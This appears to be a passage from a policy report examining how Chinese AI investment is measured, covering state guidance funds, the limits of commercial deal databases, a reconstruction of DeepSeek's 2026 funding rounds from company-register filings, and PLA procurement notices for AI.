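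Electricity discounts would appear in a company's accounts only as lower running costs. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so a discount of 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour would save it about 88 million yuan. But a low price isn't necessarily a subsidy. One national plan was meant to move heavy computing work to western provinces, where electricity costs less. If everyone there pays the same low price, an AI company that moves west saves money without special support.

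In a joint report in November 2026, the US House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party claimed that these forms of support help to explain the low prices of Chinese AI models. The committees' chairmen write in the foreword that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. Annex B, which covers the evidence on state support, is at most two pages long.

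Shareholder records can confirm that state funds and state companies are investors, but they can't show that state support makes the low prices possible. That would require comparing the value of the support, including computing that never appears as a payment, with the developers' losses. Private investors also fund companies that lose money. Wang offers another explanation: dozens of companies released nearly identical models after ChatGPT appeared, and their competition cut the price of using a model by more than 90 per cent. State money may have intensified that competition by keeping more companies in the market, so both explanations could be partly right.

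### Waste and private money

Chinese auditors have found plenty of waste. Shandong province reported in 2016 that nearly 2 billion yuan of guidance fund capital had gone into loans and financial products instead of strategic projects. In the city of Dalian, 11 of the 15 projects that one sub-fund backed fell short of expectations, and eight were in litigation when the fund tried to withdraw. Luong and colleagues at Georgetown blame inexperienced managers, official interference and too many funds with the same purpose. But auditors look for problems, and the worst cases do not show how the average fund performs. Luong and colleagues also found well-run funds that attracted private investors, and judged the model better than the subsidies it partly replaced.

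Supporters of the funds argue that the state's choices matter more than its money. When the government names a priority, local officials and private investors know where future support is likely to go. For example, after the industry ministry published guidelines for humanoid robots in November 2023, provinces set up dedicated funds and the robot maker Unitree raised nearly 1 billion yuan from state and private investors. More than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years.

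The same example can support the charge of waste. If private investors fund 150 robot makers because the state has approved the industry, many of the companies will probably fail. Wang accepts both descriptions, since the survivors are often strong companies with cheap products. Whether this is a good use of public money depends on what else the money could have achieved, which Beraja and colleagues say their study cannot settle.

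It is also unclear how much of the private money is new. A 2014 Chinese study that Luong and colleagues cite found that guidance funds pushed private investors out of places with mature venture capital markets. Beraja and colleagues found the strongest signs of private money following state money into companies that had little to show investors. These findings could both be right if state funds attract private investors to companies they would have overlooked but compete with them for companies they already wanted to fund.

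National totals also leave it unclear whether state investment attracts private money. PitchBook counted fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026). Yet the total value of Chinese AI deals has stayed at about $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024. If state investors were attracting a lot of additional private money, the total should have grown, unless other investors were leaving just as fast. Foreign investors had been pulling out for years, so the flat total may hide an increase in private Chinese money, or state money may have replaced the foreign money.

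## Databases of private investment deals

Most figures for private AI investment come from companies that sell records of deals. Western analysts often use Crunchbase, PitchBook and Preqin, while Zero2IPO and ITjuzi do similar work in China. Their staff and software gather company announcements, news reports and regulatory filings, and Crunchbase also accepts entries from its users. If nobody announces or reports a deal, it may never enter the records.

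According to *Preqin data*, a methodological note from OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy site, a typical Preqin entry records the company's name, country, age and line of business; the deal's date, stage and size; and the investors' names and countries. That list doesn't include how much each investor paid.

Researchers who use the data can't fully check it. Georgetown's CSET gets its deal data from Crunchbase, and says in the notes to its *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)* that it knows less about how Crunchbase collects and classifies information than about its sources on patents and research papers. CSET expects gaps but considers the data relatively complete.

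Some suppliers also get data from other suppliers. Stanford's AI Index takes its investment figures from Quid, a firm that tracks more than 8 million companies using data from Capital IQ and Crunchbase, according to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2025). Stanford and Georgetown therefore partly depend on the same records, so a deal missing from Crunchbase could be missing from both counts.

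### Which companies count as AI

Analysts usually use labels and keywords to decide which companies in a database are AI companies. CSET's tracker counts a company as AI if Crunchbase has tagged it as AI, if its business description contains AI terms, or if it appears in a separate CSET list with at least one AI paper or patent. Quid searches company descriptions and websites. The AI Index leaves out companies that have raised $1.5 million or less since 2013.

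The choice of measure affects which companies qualify as AI-related. *Identifying AI-Related Companies* (Arnold, Gelles and Rahkovsky, 2020) ranked 164 companies in several ways. IBM came first by AI patents but only 30th by papers at leading AI conferences. Yahoo was fourth by conference papers, but the researchers found no AI patents for it.

AI labels in investment databases miss many companies in China. *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data* (Arnold, Boisson and colleagues, 2021) applied language software to 235,000 Chinese web documents to find organisations involved in AI. The researchers checked part of the output by hand and identified 888 companies. Crunchbase or Zero2IPO's database listed 97 per cent of these, but only 184 (21 per cent) had an AI label or description in either one.

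Some of the other 704 companies had no clear connection with AI. The researchers checked 40 of them at random and confirmed meaningful AI activity by a Chinese company in 28 cases. If that proportion holds for the rest, and all 184 labelled companies are in fact AI companies, the databases had labelled about 27 per cent of the AI companies in the sample.

Whether a missing label matters depends on what an analyst is studying. One of the unlabelled companies was Sichuan Changhong, which makes televisions with voice control. An analyst tracking who develops AI models can leave it out, but one studying how widely Chinese industry uses AI would want to include it. The researchers expected the American records to have similar gaps but had not tested this, so their work does not show which way the gaps skew the comparison between the two countries.

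### Georgetown's 2020 study

In *Tracking AI Investment* (CSET, 2020), Zachary Arnold, Ilya Rahkovsky and Tina Huang turned such records into national totals. They searched company descriptions in two commercial databases, Crunchbase and Refinitiv, for AI terms. They then counted venture capital, private equity, and mergers and acquisitions in AI-focused companies that were not publicly traded, including state-owned ones.

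For 2019, they found nearly $40 billion of disclosed investment in more than 3,100 deals. American companies received $25.2 billion of it, or 64 per cent. Chinese AI investment roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017, then fell back close to its earlier level.

Including acquisitions made China's share noticeably smaller, because acquisitions were a large part of AI investment elsewhere. The OECD excludes mergers and sales of existing shares from its count, since the money goes to other investors instead of the start-up. Its method is better for measuring how much money companies have available for development. Georgetown's method also counts what a large company pays to take over a small one's technology and staff.

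Many buyers and investors keep the price secret. CSET's tracker fills these gaps with the median price of deals at a similar stage, in the same country and year. Suppose three early-stage Chinese rounds raised $2 million, $3 million and $40 million, and investors did not disclose the size of a fourth. The tracker would count the fourth as $3 million, the median. The average would be $15 million because of the one large deal. The median is safer for ordinary rounds, but it will badly understate a large deal whose price investors kept secret.

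Arnold gives both sets of figures for 2019 in Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*:

| Where the company is | Published prices ($ billion) | With estimates for the rest ($ billion) | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.2 | 47.5 | 1,412 |
| China | 5.4 | 7.2 | 297 |
| Israel | 3.1 | 5.6 | 141 |
| United Kingdom | 1.7 | 2.6 | 259 |
| Japan | 0.5 | 1.6 | 67 |

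The estimates nearly double the American total but raise the Chinese total by only a third, so the American lead grows from 4.6:1 to 6.6:1 for the same deals. The trend also depends on whether one measures the number of deals or their value. Between 2015 and 2019, the number of Chinese deals more than quadrupled, while their published value rose by 71 per cent.

### Whose money is in a round

Databases of private investment deals are poor at showing how much money came from each country. Suppose seven Chinese investors and one foreign fund put $400 million into a Chinese AI company, with $20 million coming from the foreign fund. The database records only the total and the eight names. An analyst adding up investment by nationality will usually credit the full $400 million to every country with an investor in the round, which makes the foreign contribution look 20 times larger than it was.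 Adding the two countries' totals would then count the $400 million twice.

Splitting the money equally among the investors would still credit the foreign fund with $50 million, two and a half times what it paid. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, a dataset built with CSET, warns that investors rarely disclose their individual contributions, so nobody can calculate the total investment from a particular country. Its cross-border figures instead give the total value of all deals with at least one investor from that country.

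CSET faced this difficulty in a 2023 study of American investment in Chinese AI companies. Between 2015 and 2021, 167 US investors took part in 401 of the 2,299 deals in the data, or 17 per cent. Those deals brought 251 companies $40.2 billion, or 37 per cent of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised. CSET states that how much of the $40.2 billion came from US investors is unknown.

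Some journalists misreported how much of the $40 billion came from American investors. KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, a Nikkei Asia article, attributes all of it to them. The South China Morning Post, covering the same study, correctly reported that the American firms' share was unclear.

The $40.2 billion is an upper limit on what American investors paid in these deals, and the true sum may be far lower. If Americans supplied a fifth of the money, for example, they would have invested about $8 billion. Deals with an American investor averaged about $100 million, compared with about $37 million for the others. Large rounds often have many investors, so counting the full amount as American is likely to cause an especially large error.

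The number of deals is more reliable than the dollar figure, because counting deals requires only the investors' names and nationalities. But nationality isn't always clear. CSET assigns each investment firm to the country where it has its headquarters, so a San Francisco firm that invests mainly Chinese money counts as American. Investors who stay anonymous are left out of the count.

### Chinese and Gulf money abroad

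The same method gives a rough picture of where Chinese investors put their money. The 2020 study found that they took part in 7 per cent of AI deals worldwide, mostly in Chinese companies. Their share of deals involving American AI companies fell from 5 per cent in 2016 to 2 per cent in 2019. That share is small, but Kagan, Gelles and Arnold (2021) found in *From China to San Francisco* that China was the most common location of foreign investors in top American AI start-ups.

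In a later summary of its research, CSET reported that Chinese investment in AI companies abroad between 2010 and 2021 went mainly to the United States. Australia, India and Japan each had more AI investment activity with China than with one another. In Southeast Asia, Chinese investors were less active than American ones, though their investment was growing. The summary describes the Chinese total for the United States as funds transferred from China, but according to a note to its chart, the figures are for whole funding rounds.

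CSET also found that Chinese investors had put little capital into Russian AI companies by 2021, despite reports of growing technological cooperation between the two countries. The finding is stronger because CSET counted whole funding rounds, which exaggerates foreign investment, and the total was still small. It could be wrong if Crunchbase covers Russian companies poorly, or if the money came through government agreements instead of share purchases. The data also don't cover Chinese investment since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

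Gulf investors have also invested in Chinese AI. In May 2024 the Financial Times reported that Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, had joined a round of about $400 million for the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI. The fund was a minority investor, but a count based on the full value of each round would include the whole $400 million as Saudi-backed investment in Chinese AI.

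The best-known national totals wouldn't show Saudi investment in AI companies abroad, because they assign money to the country of the company that receives it. The AI Index lists $2.0 billion for Saudi Arabia in 2025. This is the amount that AI companies there raised, and it doesn't include what Saudi funds spent abroad.

### The AI Index totals

The investment chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Britain came third with $5.9 billion. The previous edition gave $109.1 billion for the United States and $9.3 billion for China in 2024, a ratio of about 12 to 1.

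The ratio nearly doubled in a year, mainly because American companies raised much more. Chinese investment also grew, by 32 per cent. From 2013 to 2025, American companies raised $757.3 billion and Chinese companies $131.8 billion, a ratio of less than 6 to 1. Without 2025, it would be about 4 to 1. A policymaker who quotes only the latest ratio would therefore overstate the American lead in private AI investment over the whole period.

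A few very large deals account for much of the recent difference between American and Chinese totals. In 2025 the American developer Anthropic raised $13 billion in one round, more than Quid recorded for all of China that year, and OpenAI announced a $40 billion round. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), which presents a similar series from CSET, warns that such deals can cause big swings from year to year. Counting companies instead of dollars reduces the influence of these deals. In 2025, 1,953 American AI companies received their first recorded funding, compared with 161 in China, a ratio of 12 to 1.

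Stanford's AI Index appears to leave deals of undisclosed size out of its investment total. Its average deal size of $66.5 million is the $344.7 billion global total divided by the 5,181 deals of known size. Another 324 deals, about 6 per cent of all deals, had no published size. If Chinese investors disclose deal sizes less often than American ones, China's total will be too low relative to the American one, though in Georgetown's 2019 data the missing sizes mattered more for the United States.

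Stanford HAI warns that these figures leave out government-backed funding such as China's guidance funds, and gives the $184 billion estimate discussed earlier for what those funds put into AI companies. Adding that sum to the private total would count some of the money twice. "Private" describes how a company raises money, so the database already includes the full value of ordinary venture rounds, even though state funds often join them.

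Databases of private investment deals omit money that companies receive outside share deals. In China, this includes research grants, state bank loans and free computing. Stanford HAI estimates that the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. It compares this 12-year total with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. The databases also omit spending by listed companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Google and Microsoft.

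The AI Index's timeline for 2025 also repeats the tenfold error about China's national venture capital fund, listing it at $138 billion.

### Evidence from the investors themselves

Investment firms know exactly how much they put into each company. For *The CCP's Investors* (February 2024), the House Select Committee on the CCP used information from five American venture firms: GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Walden International. The firms identified their Chinese investments in AI and semiconductors and gave details of some that the committee selected. The committee also interviewed senior executives at several of the firms.

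The committee found that the five investors had put at least $3 billion into Chinese technology companies that it linked to the military, human rights abuses or the country's chip ambitions. More than $1.9 billion went to AI companies, including over $1 billion that Sequoia invested in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Smaller sums went to companies now on US blacklists, including more than $190 million to AI companies listed for supporting the Chinese military.

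These figures avoid the attribution problem because they cover the firms' own investments instead of whole rounds. But the committee argues that they greatly understate American investment in the two industries. It examined only venture capital from five firms, and focused on companies with public links to the army or to abuses. One of the smaller firms had invested more than $700 million in Chinese chips and AI since 2010, and the $3 billion includes only a fraction of that. Another firm gave partial information suggesting that its chip investments alone totaled billions of dollars.

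The firms didn't provide everything the committee wanted, either. GSR cited Chinese data rules when it refused to give exact amounts for five companies, and disclosed only their total, $15 million. Another firm told investigators that the Chinese government was pressing venture firms not to cooperate.

The total may also include money that wasn't American. Venture firms invest other people's money, and the committee counted their yuan funds as well as their dollar funds. Sequoia told investigators that its Chinese arm's yuan funds had no American investors. The committee included such funds because they shared managers, contacts and reputation with the American business. That is a good reason if the concern is expertise, but a weaker one if the concern is where the money came from.

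Internal documents also record why a firm invested, which a deal database doesn't show. In a memo about a company linked to the Chinese military, GGV cited likely government support under the Made in China 2025 industrial plan as a reason to invest. Walden made a similar argument about the chipmaker SMIC. These memos are direct evidence that state priorities influenced some foreign investors, but they don't show how common this was among firms the committee did not examine.

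In 2023 Sequoia separated its Chinese business into a new company, HongShan. Americans were still the largest source of the Chinese arm's capital that year, according to the committee. But HongShan's investments would count as Chinese under CSET's headquarters rule.

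## Company registers, share prospectuses and the case of DeepSeek

China's business register can often help an analyst work out how much each investor paid in a funding round, which deal databases seldom show. Companies must file their shareholders, registered capital and line of business with the market regulator, which publishes the entries online. Commercial services such as Qichacha and Tianyancha copy the entries and link each company to its owners. A partnership that exists only to hold shares has its own entry, which lists its partners and their percentage stakes.

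Registered capital is the nominal sum that shareholders have promised to contribute, and it is a poor guide to what investors paid for their shares. If a start-up has registered capital of 9 million yuan and an investor pays 1 billion yuan for a tenth of the company, the registered capital need only rise to 10 million. The other 999 million goes into the company's reserves, which the register doesn't show. Even the nominal sum may be unpaid, since shareholders of a limited company generally have up to five years to pay it.

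The register also omits private agreements between shareholders, so an investor with 1 per cent of a company may have a veto over its sale that does not appear in the public entry.

### Following ownership upward

To find out whether a shareholder is state-backed, an analyst opens its register entry, then the entries of its owners, and continues until the trail reaches a person, a listed company or a government body. For example, one of DeepSeek's indirect owners is an investment arm of China Mobile. Above it is the listed telecoms operator, and above that is a state group under the central government's asset commission. The trail may stop early if a fund is registered abroad or a partner holds the stake for someone else.

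Multiplying the percentages along each ownership chain gives an owner's economic share but not the owner's voting power, because a partnership's general partner usually votes all the shares the partnership holds, however little capital the general partner has put in.

The two measures already differed widely at DeepSeek before it took any outside money. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％* reports that a register change in April 2026 raised founder Liang Wenfeng's direct stake from 1 to 34 per cent. A partnership held the other 66 per cent. Tianyancha calculated that Liang had 84.29 per cent of the economic interest and 100 per cent of the votes, which is consistent with him owning about three-quarters of the partnership and controlling all of it.

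### The June round

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026. Mint, carrying a Wall Street Journal report, put the total at more than $7.4 billion, including about $3 billion from Liang. Most outside investors had to pay into a limited partnership that he manages and agree to keep their stakes for five years. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, the state fund set up in 2025, bought about $150 million of shares directly. It had planned to invest far more and perhaps lead the round.

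The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* adds that investors in the partnership cannot vote, while the national fund can and is exempt from the lock-up. Reuters, the article's source, was citing the technology news site The Information and could not verify the report at the time.

DeepSeek never announced the round, so the early accounts all relied on unnamed sources. In July they could be checked against the company register. According to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), the investors' partnership now held about 8.52 per cent of DeepSeek and the national fund about 0.28 per cent. Registered capital had risen from 15 million yuan to 16.45 million, so the new capital made up 8.8 per cent of the total, equal to the two newcomers' combined stake.

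A price for DeepSeek emerged because Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker listed in Shenzhen, had to tell its shareholders about a small investment in a fund run by Monolith, a Chinese venture firm. Reuters' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026) reports that the fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 per cent of DeepSeek. That price implies a value of 350.88 billion yuan for the whole company.

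Korrun's disclosure also confirms the chain of ownership. Korrun's subsidiary supplied 40 million of the fund's 2.9 billion yuan, or 1.38 per cent. According to the register, Monolith held 9.7 per cent of the investors' partnership, which held 8.52 per cent of DeepSeek. Multiplying the three percentages gives 0.0114 per cent, the figure in Korrun's filing.

Reuters cautions that the filing doesn't specify whether the fund bought new or existing shares, or what rights came with them, so the price may not reflect the round's official valuation. But another listed company, Jiuan Medical, disclosed paying 750 million yuan for about 0.21 per cent, which implies a valuation of roughly 357 billion. Rounding in the 0.21 per cent is enough to explain the difference between the two valuations. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cited a source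 who put the valuation at about 400 billion yuan, which now looks some 14 per cent too high.

At a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, the outside investors' 8.8 per cent stake cost about 31 billion yuan. This matches the press reports, which had put the round at about 51 billion yuan, with some 20 billion from Liang and the rest from other investors. The national fund's 0.28 per cent stake comes to 0.98 billion yuan, or about $145 million.

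Liang's own 20 billion does not appear in the July change, because the partnership and the national fund account for all the new capital. He may have paid it with the April increase, or in a form that the register does not record. An analyst who relied on the July entry and Korrun's price would therefore have calculated the outside investment correctly but badly underestimated the size of the round.

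### The October round

DeepSeek was soon raising money again. The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the company raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and ended with about 100 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes investors including some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. The Chinese technology site 智东西 relays in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) that DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors, with 27 per cent coming from state investors, compared with 2 per cent in June.

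DeepSeek's registered capital rose in November from 16.45 million yuan to 19.92 million, an increase of 21.1 per cent, IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* reports from the official register. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026) notes that the register entry did not give the size of the funding deal and that DeepSeek had not confirmed one. It cites media reports of a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, including the new funding.

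For every 100 yuan of capital before the increase, there are now 121.1 yuan, so the new shareholders own 21.1/121.1, or 17.4 per cent, of the company rather than 21.1 per cent. At a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, their stake is worth about 107 billion yuan ($16 billion), within 2 per cent of the reported sum. If the valuation excluded the new money, they would have invested 21.1 per cent of the valuation, or 130 billion yuan, so the close match suggests that it included the new money.

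The valuation is uncertain. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator*, in The Standard, gives 607.8 billion yuan, which would put the round at 106 billion yuan.

The partners' percentage stakes allow a better test that needs no valuation. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, lists nearly all 31 investors who joined the new partnership. The internet company Tencent has 9.5653 per cent. If that stake cost 10 billion yuan, as the press reported in October, the whole partnership raised 104.5 billion. Monolith's 7.174 per cent then comes to 7.5 billion yuan and the investment firm Boyu's 3.3479 per cent to 3.5 billion, which both match the October reports. Many of the other stakes also convert to round sums, such as 8 billion, 5 billion and 500 million yuan.

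A small part of the new capital is held outside the partnership. According to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026), the partnership holds 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek, less than the 17.427 per cent that the new capital represents. The remaining 0.16 per cent would be worth about 1 billion yuan, which is what the national fund reportedly invested this time. Adding it to the partnership's 104.5 billion gives 105.5 billion, the reported total. Journalists had published these sums before the register changed, so they can't have derived them from the filing. The filing therefore strongly supports the reports, though the company has still not confirmed the price.

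The same records contain another figure that could mislead. The partnership's own entry gives its committed capital as 3.44 billion yuan, about a thirtieth of what investors appear to have paid. This is almost exactly 1,000 times the 3,438,974 yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital that the partnership holds. Whoever filed the figure probably scaled it to the registered capital, and it has no visible connection with the price investors paid.

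Entries also go out of date quickly. The register recorded another change of investors on 24 November, a week after the funding change, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务*. An analyst should save a dated copy of each entry before calculating anything from it.

### How much of the money came from the state

The register makes it possible to rebuild the 27 per cent as well. The sums below assume that the partnership raised 104.5 billion yuan:

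| State-linked investor in the October round | Share of the partnership (%) | Implied sum (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65 | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65 | 8.0 |
| Fund linked to the insurer China Life | 4.78 | 5.0 |
| China Telecom | 2.87 | 3.0 |
| Two vehicles of the investment bank CICC | 1.91 | 2.0 |
| Fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.60 | 1.7 |
| All | 26.47 | 27.7 |

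Including the national fund's 1 billion yuan, state-linked investors supplied 28.7 billion of the 105.5 billion yuan, or 27 per cent. The match suggests that The Information used a similar definition.

A narrower definition that excludes CITIC Securities, CICC and SMIC gives a much lower state share of 16 per cent. CITIC Securities and CICC are listed financial firms that may have invested for profit like any other bank, and SMIC has private shareholders as well as state ones. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* gives the state share as "over one-fifth".

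The true share could also be higher, because the count treats private funds as wholly private. 杨 reports that 13 listed companies invested in Monolith's fund, including Zijin Mining, whose largest shareholder is a county government's investment company. Other funds in the list may also hold state money. Tracing every partner in every fund would take a lot of work, and the analyst would still have to decide how much state ownership makes a company state-linked.

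The rise from 2 to 27 per cent is real but slightly exaggerated. The 2 per cent for June covers only the national fund's money, as a share of a total that includes Liang's 20 billion yuan. The fund's share of outside money alone was 3 per cent.

The 27 per cent is a share of a funding round, and the state-linked stake in DeepSeek itself is only roughly 5 per cent. The state-linked partners hold 26.47 per cent of a partnership that owns 17.265 per cent of the company, which gives them about 4.6 per cent. The national fund's direct holdings from the two rounds make up the rest. Liang still has about 67 per cent, according to IT之家's figures.

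### What Zhipu and MiniMax had to publish

Prospectuses, the documents that companies publish before selling shares to the public, are a much better guide to a company's spending than the amount it has raised, because they contain audited accounts. DeepSeek's rivals Zhipu and MiniMax both published prospectuses before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Zhipu's prospectus showed research spending of about 2.2 billion yuan in 2024, seven times its revenue of about 312 million. Computing services took roughly 70 per cent of the research money. The company lost nearly 3 billion yuan that year. MiniMax, which reported in dollars, spent about $189 million on research in 2024 and had revenue of about $31 million. It lost $465 million, but much of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of investors' preferred shares. Without that charge and similar items, it lost about $244 million.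 An analyst comparing the two companies' losses should check that both figures treat such charges the same way.

These accounts are among the best public evidence of what a Chinese developer pays for compute, but they do not show how much compute it got, since some of the bills may be subsidised. Accounting rules require companies to disclose government grants, but allow them to leave help out of the figures if nobody can reasonably value it. Free time on an idle public data centre might well be such help.

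Prospectuses also identify major shareholders. MiniMax's largest outside shareholder was Alibaba, a private company, while Zhipu had taken a good deal of local state money. HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă* reports, citing Reuters, that an industrial fund of the state-backed Hangzhou City Investment Group joined a round of more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025. Zhongguancun Science City, a state-backed investor from Beijing, had joined a 3 billion yuan round in December 2024. Zhipu said it would use the Hangzhou round partly to serve companies in Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province, which looks like the kind of local condition guidance funds often set.

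DeepSeek may soon publish similar accounts, as it reportedly plans to file for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market by the end of 2026. Zhipu's research spending in 2024 was only 2 per cent of what DeepSeek raised in October, so guessing DeepSeek's costs from Zhipu's would be rash.

### What foreign analysts can no longer see

Since about 2022 China has made corporate records much harder to use from abroad. Tianyancha and Qichacha restricted foreign users. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Wind, a leading Chinese financial data service, had stopped giving some overseas clients company registration records. According to the newspaper, officials had become alarmed by American think-tank research based on open Chinese sources, including work by Georgetown's CSET. CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic publications, also cut back foreign access in spring 2023.

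Using human sources became riskier at the same time. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five Chinese employees. A revised counter-espionage law that took effect in July extended the definition of spying to documents and data that bear on national security or interests, without clearly limiting what counts. A local researcher can't be sure that copying ownership records for a foreign client is safe.

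The DeepSeek case shows that registry information still becomes public. Chinese newspapers published the list of partners within two days of the November change, and anyone abroad could read the reports. But journalists do this for famous companies, and no newspaper will trace the owners of an obscure sensor maker that sells to the army.

Analysts have also lost much of their ability to search company records in bulk. Beraja and colleagues' study of government funds depended on Tianyancha's records. A foreign team starting now would need old copies, a commercial reseller or partners in China. Old copies are particularly poor for tracking DeepSeek, whose register entry changed in April and July 2026 and twice that November.

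Some ownership information was missing even before the restrictions. For joint-stock companies, the form a Chinese company normally adopts before listing, the register shows the founding shareholders but doesn't record later transfers. To trace those, analysts depend on the prospectus and, after listing, on annual reports.

### Does a small stake give the state control?

Some commentators see the national fund's 2026 investment as a sign that Beijing has gained some control over DeepSeek. CIW's newsletter article *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* argues that any company doing business with DeepSeek is now effectively dealing with both Liang and Beijing. Tencent paid ten times as much as the national fund in June but got no vote.

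The fund seems to own about 0.4 per cent of DeepSeek after both rounds, so its vote has very little numerical weight. According to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), China Mobile and the other state-linked partners have no votes, because Liang's company runs the October partnership, though it holds only 0.0001 per cent of the partnership's capital. If votes follow registered capital, Liang controls more than 99 per cent of them.

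Even a tiny stake can be powerful if it comes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got to name one of its three directors. Nobody has reported a similar right at DeepSeek, but one could exist in a private agreement, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that there is none.

The negotiations offer some evidence that Liang had the upper hand. The national fund got far less than it had once planned. 杨 reports that some state investors stayed out of the October round because their rules barred them from joining the partnership, and that DeepSeek told investors who wanted better terms that there was nothing to discuss. It also rejected at least one would-be investor that several funds were competing to bring in. A company under the state's control would have had trouble turning state investors away. But officials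 may have cared little about the terms if they had other ways to influence the company.

Governments can also influence companies without owning shares in them. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) made its case against DeepSeek more than a year before any state fund owned shares in the company. It argued that DeepSeek's app sent American users' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, and that its model censored answers as Chinese law requires. The military company was China Mobile, which later became one of the largest investors in the October round. If the committee was right, DeepSeek was already serving the state's purposes before the state held any shares, so the new stakes would add little to the case and selling them would not remove the concern.

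DeepSeek's research goals suggest considerable independence. Liang told investors in May that his only interest was making models more intelligent, according to Jiang, although some investors were pressing for more revenue. He also promised to keep pursuing artificial general intelligence, a goal that Chan told Congress Chinese policymakers do not share. Yet DeepSeek has helped Huawei and other Chinese chip companies run powerful models on their products, in line with Beijing's aim of technological self-sufficiency. It was doing this before the national fund invested, and American export controls give it a strong commercial reason to want better Chinese chips, so the work doesn't prove that officials ordered it.

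Much of the disagreement is about what "control" means. Votes determine who can replace DeepSeek's management, and Liang holds almost all of them. Whether Chinese officials could obtain the company's data or redirect its work depends mainly on Chinese law and the company's dependence on state favour, and a 5 per cent stake makes little difference to that risk. The shareholdings are better evidence of who expects to profit. They also show which state companies may want DeepSeek as a partner, since a telecoms operator can sell DeepSeek's models to business customers along with cloud services. A STAR Market prospectus would have to describe DeepSeek's voting arrangements, and could reveal whether the national fund has rights beyond those attached to its shares.

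## Military procurement notices

To find out who sells AI to China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), analysts read procurement notices, because company registers identify a firm's owners but not its customers. The PLA and the state companies that arm it advertise many of their purchases so that suppliers can compete, and they often announce the winner and the price afterwards. These notices are probably the best public evidence of what the PLA wants from AI, because a unit that spends money on a product must see some use for it, while officers who write about future wars may only be speculating.

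An invitation to bid shows that the military wants something, even if nobody can make it yet. An award shows which supplier won the contract, but it doesn't prove that the goods arrived or worked.

### Georgetown's 2021 study

In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown's CSET analysed 66,207 notices that PLA units and state arms companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced contract awards for equipment, including software. They focused on 18,354 public awards, which gave details such as the buyer, the budget and the winner.

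The PLA's service branches awarded only 3,726 of those contracts. Most of the others came from state arms groups, such as the aerospace group CASC, and their hundreds of subsidiaries. A "PLA contract" in this study is therefore often a purchase by a company that supplies the PLA.

The researchers identified AI contracts by searching contract names for 14 terms, including "algorithm", "unmanned", "intelligent" and "learning". This produced 523 matches, many of them irrelevant. "Learning" also matched contracts for military education, and "robot" matched ordinary factory machinery. With help from Elicit, an AI research assistant, the researchers discarded 180 matches, leaving 343, or 1.9 per cent of the public awards. The share was about one in 20 among the service branches' own contracts.

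The definition of AI was still broad. Nearly all the vehicles in the sample had "intelligent" in their descriptions, but Fedasiuk and colleagues could not tell whether the vehicles used machine learning, or even whether each one flew itself or had a remote pilot. The search could also miss AI software whose name did not suggest AI.

Of the 343 contracts, 121 were for vehicles, mostly aircraft. Another 63 were for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, and 29 for information operations, which covers both propaganda and electronic warfare. The PLA also bought AI for training, command and target recognition, but less often. For example, the ground forces ordered $900,000 worth of "drone swarm targets", and a military university ordered a system to group online opinions by theme. Many of the purchases were more mundane, such as equipment to test satellites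 or find faults in machinery.

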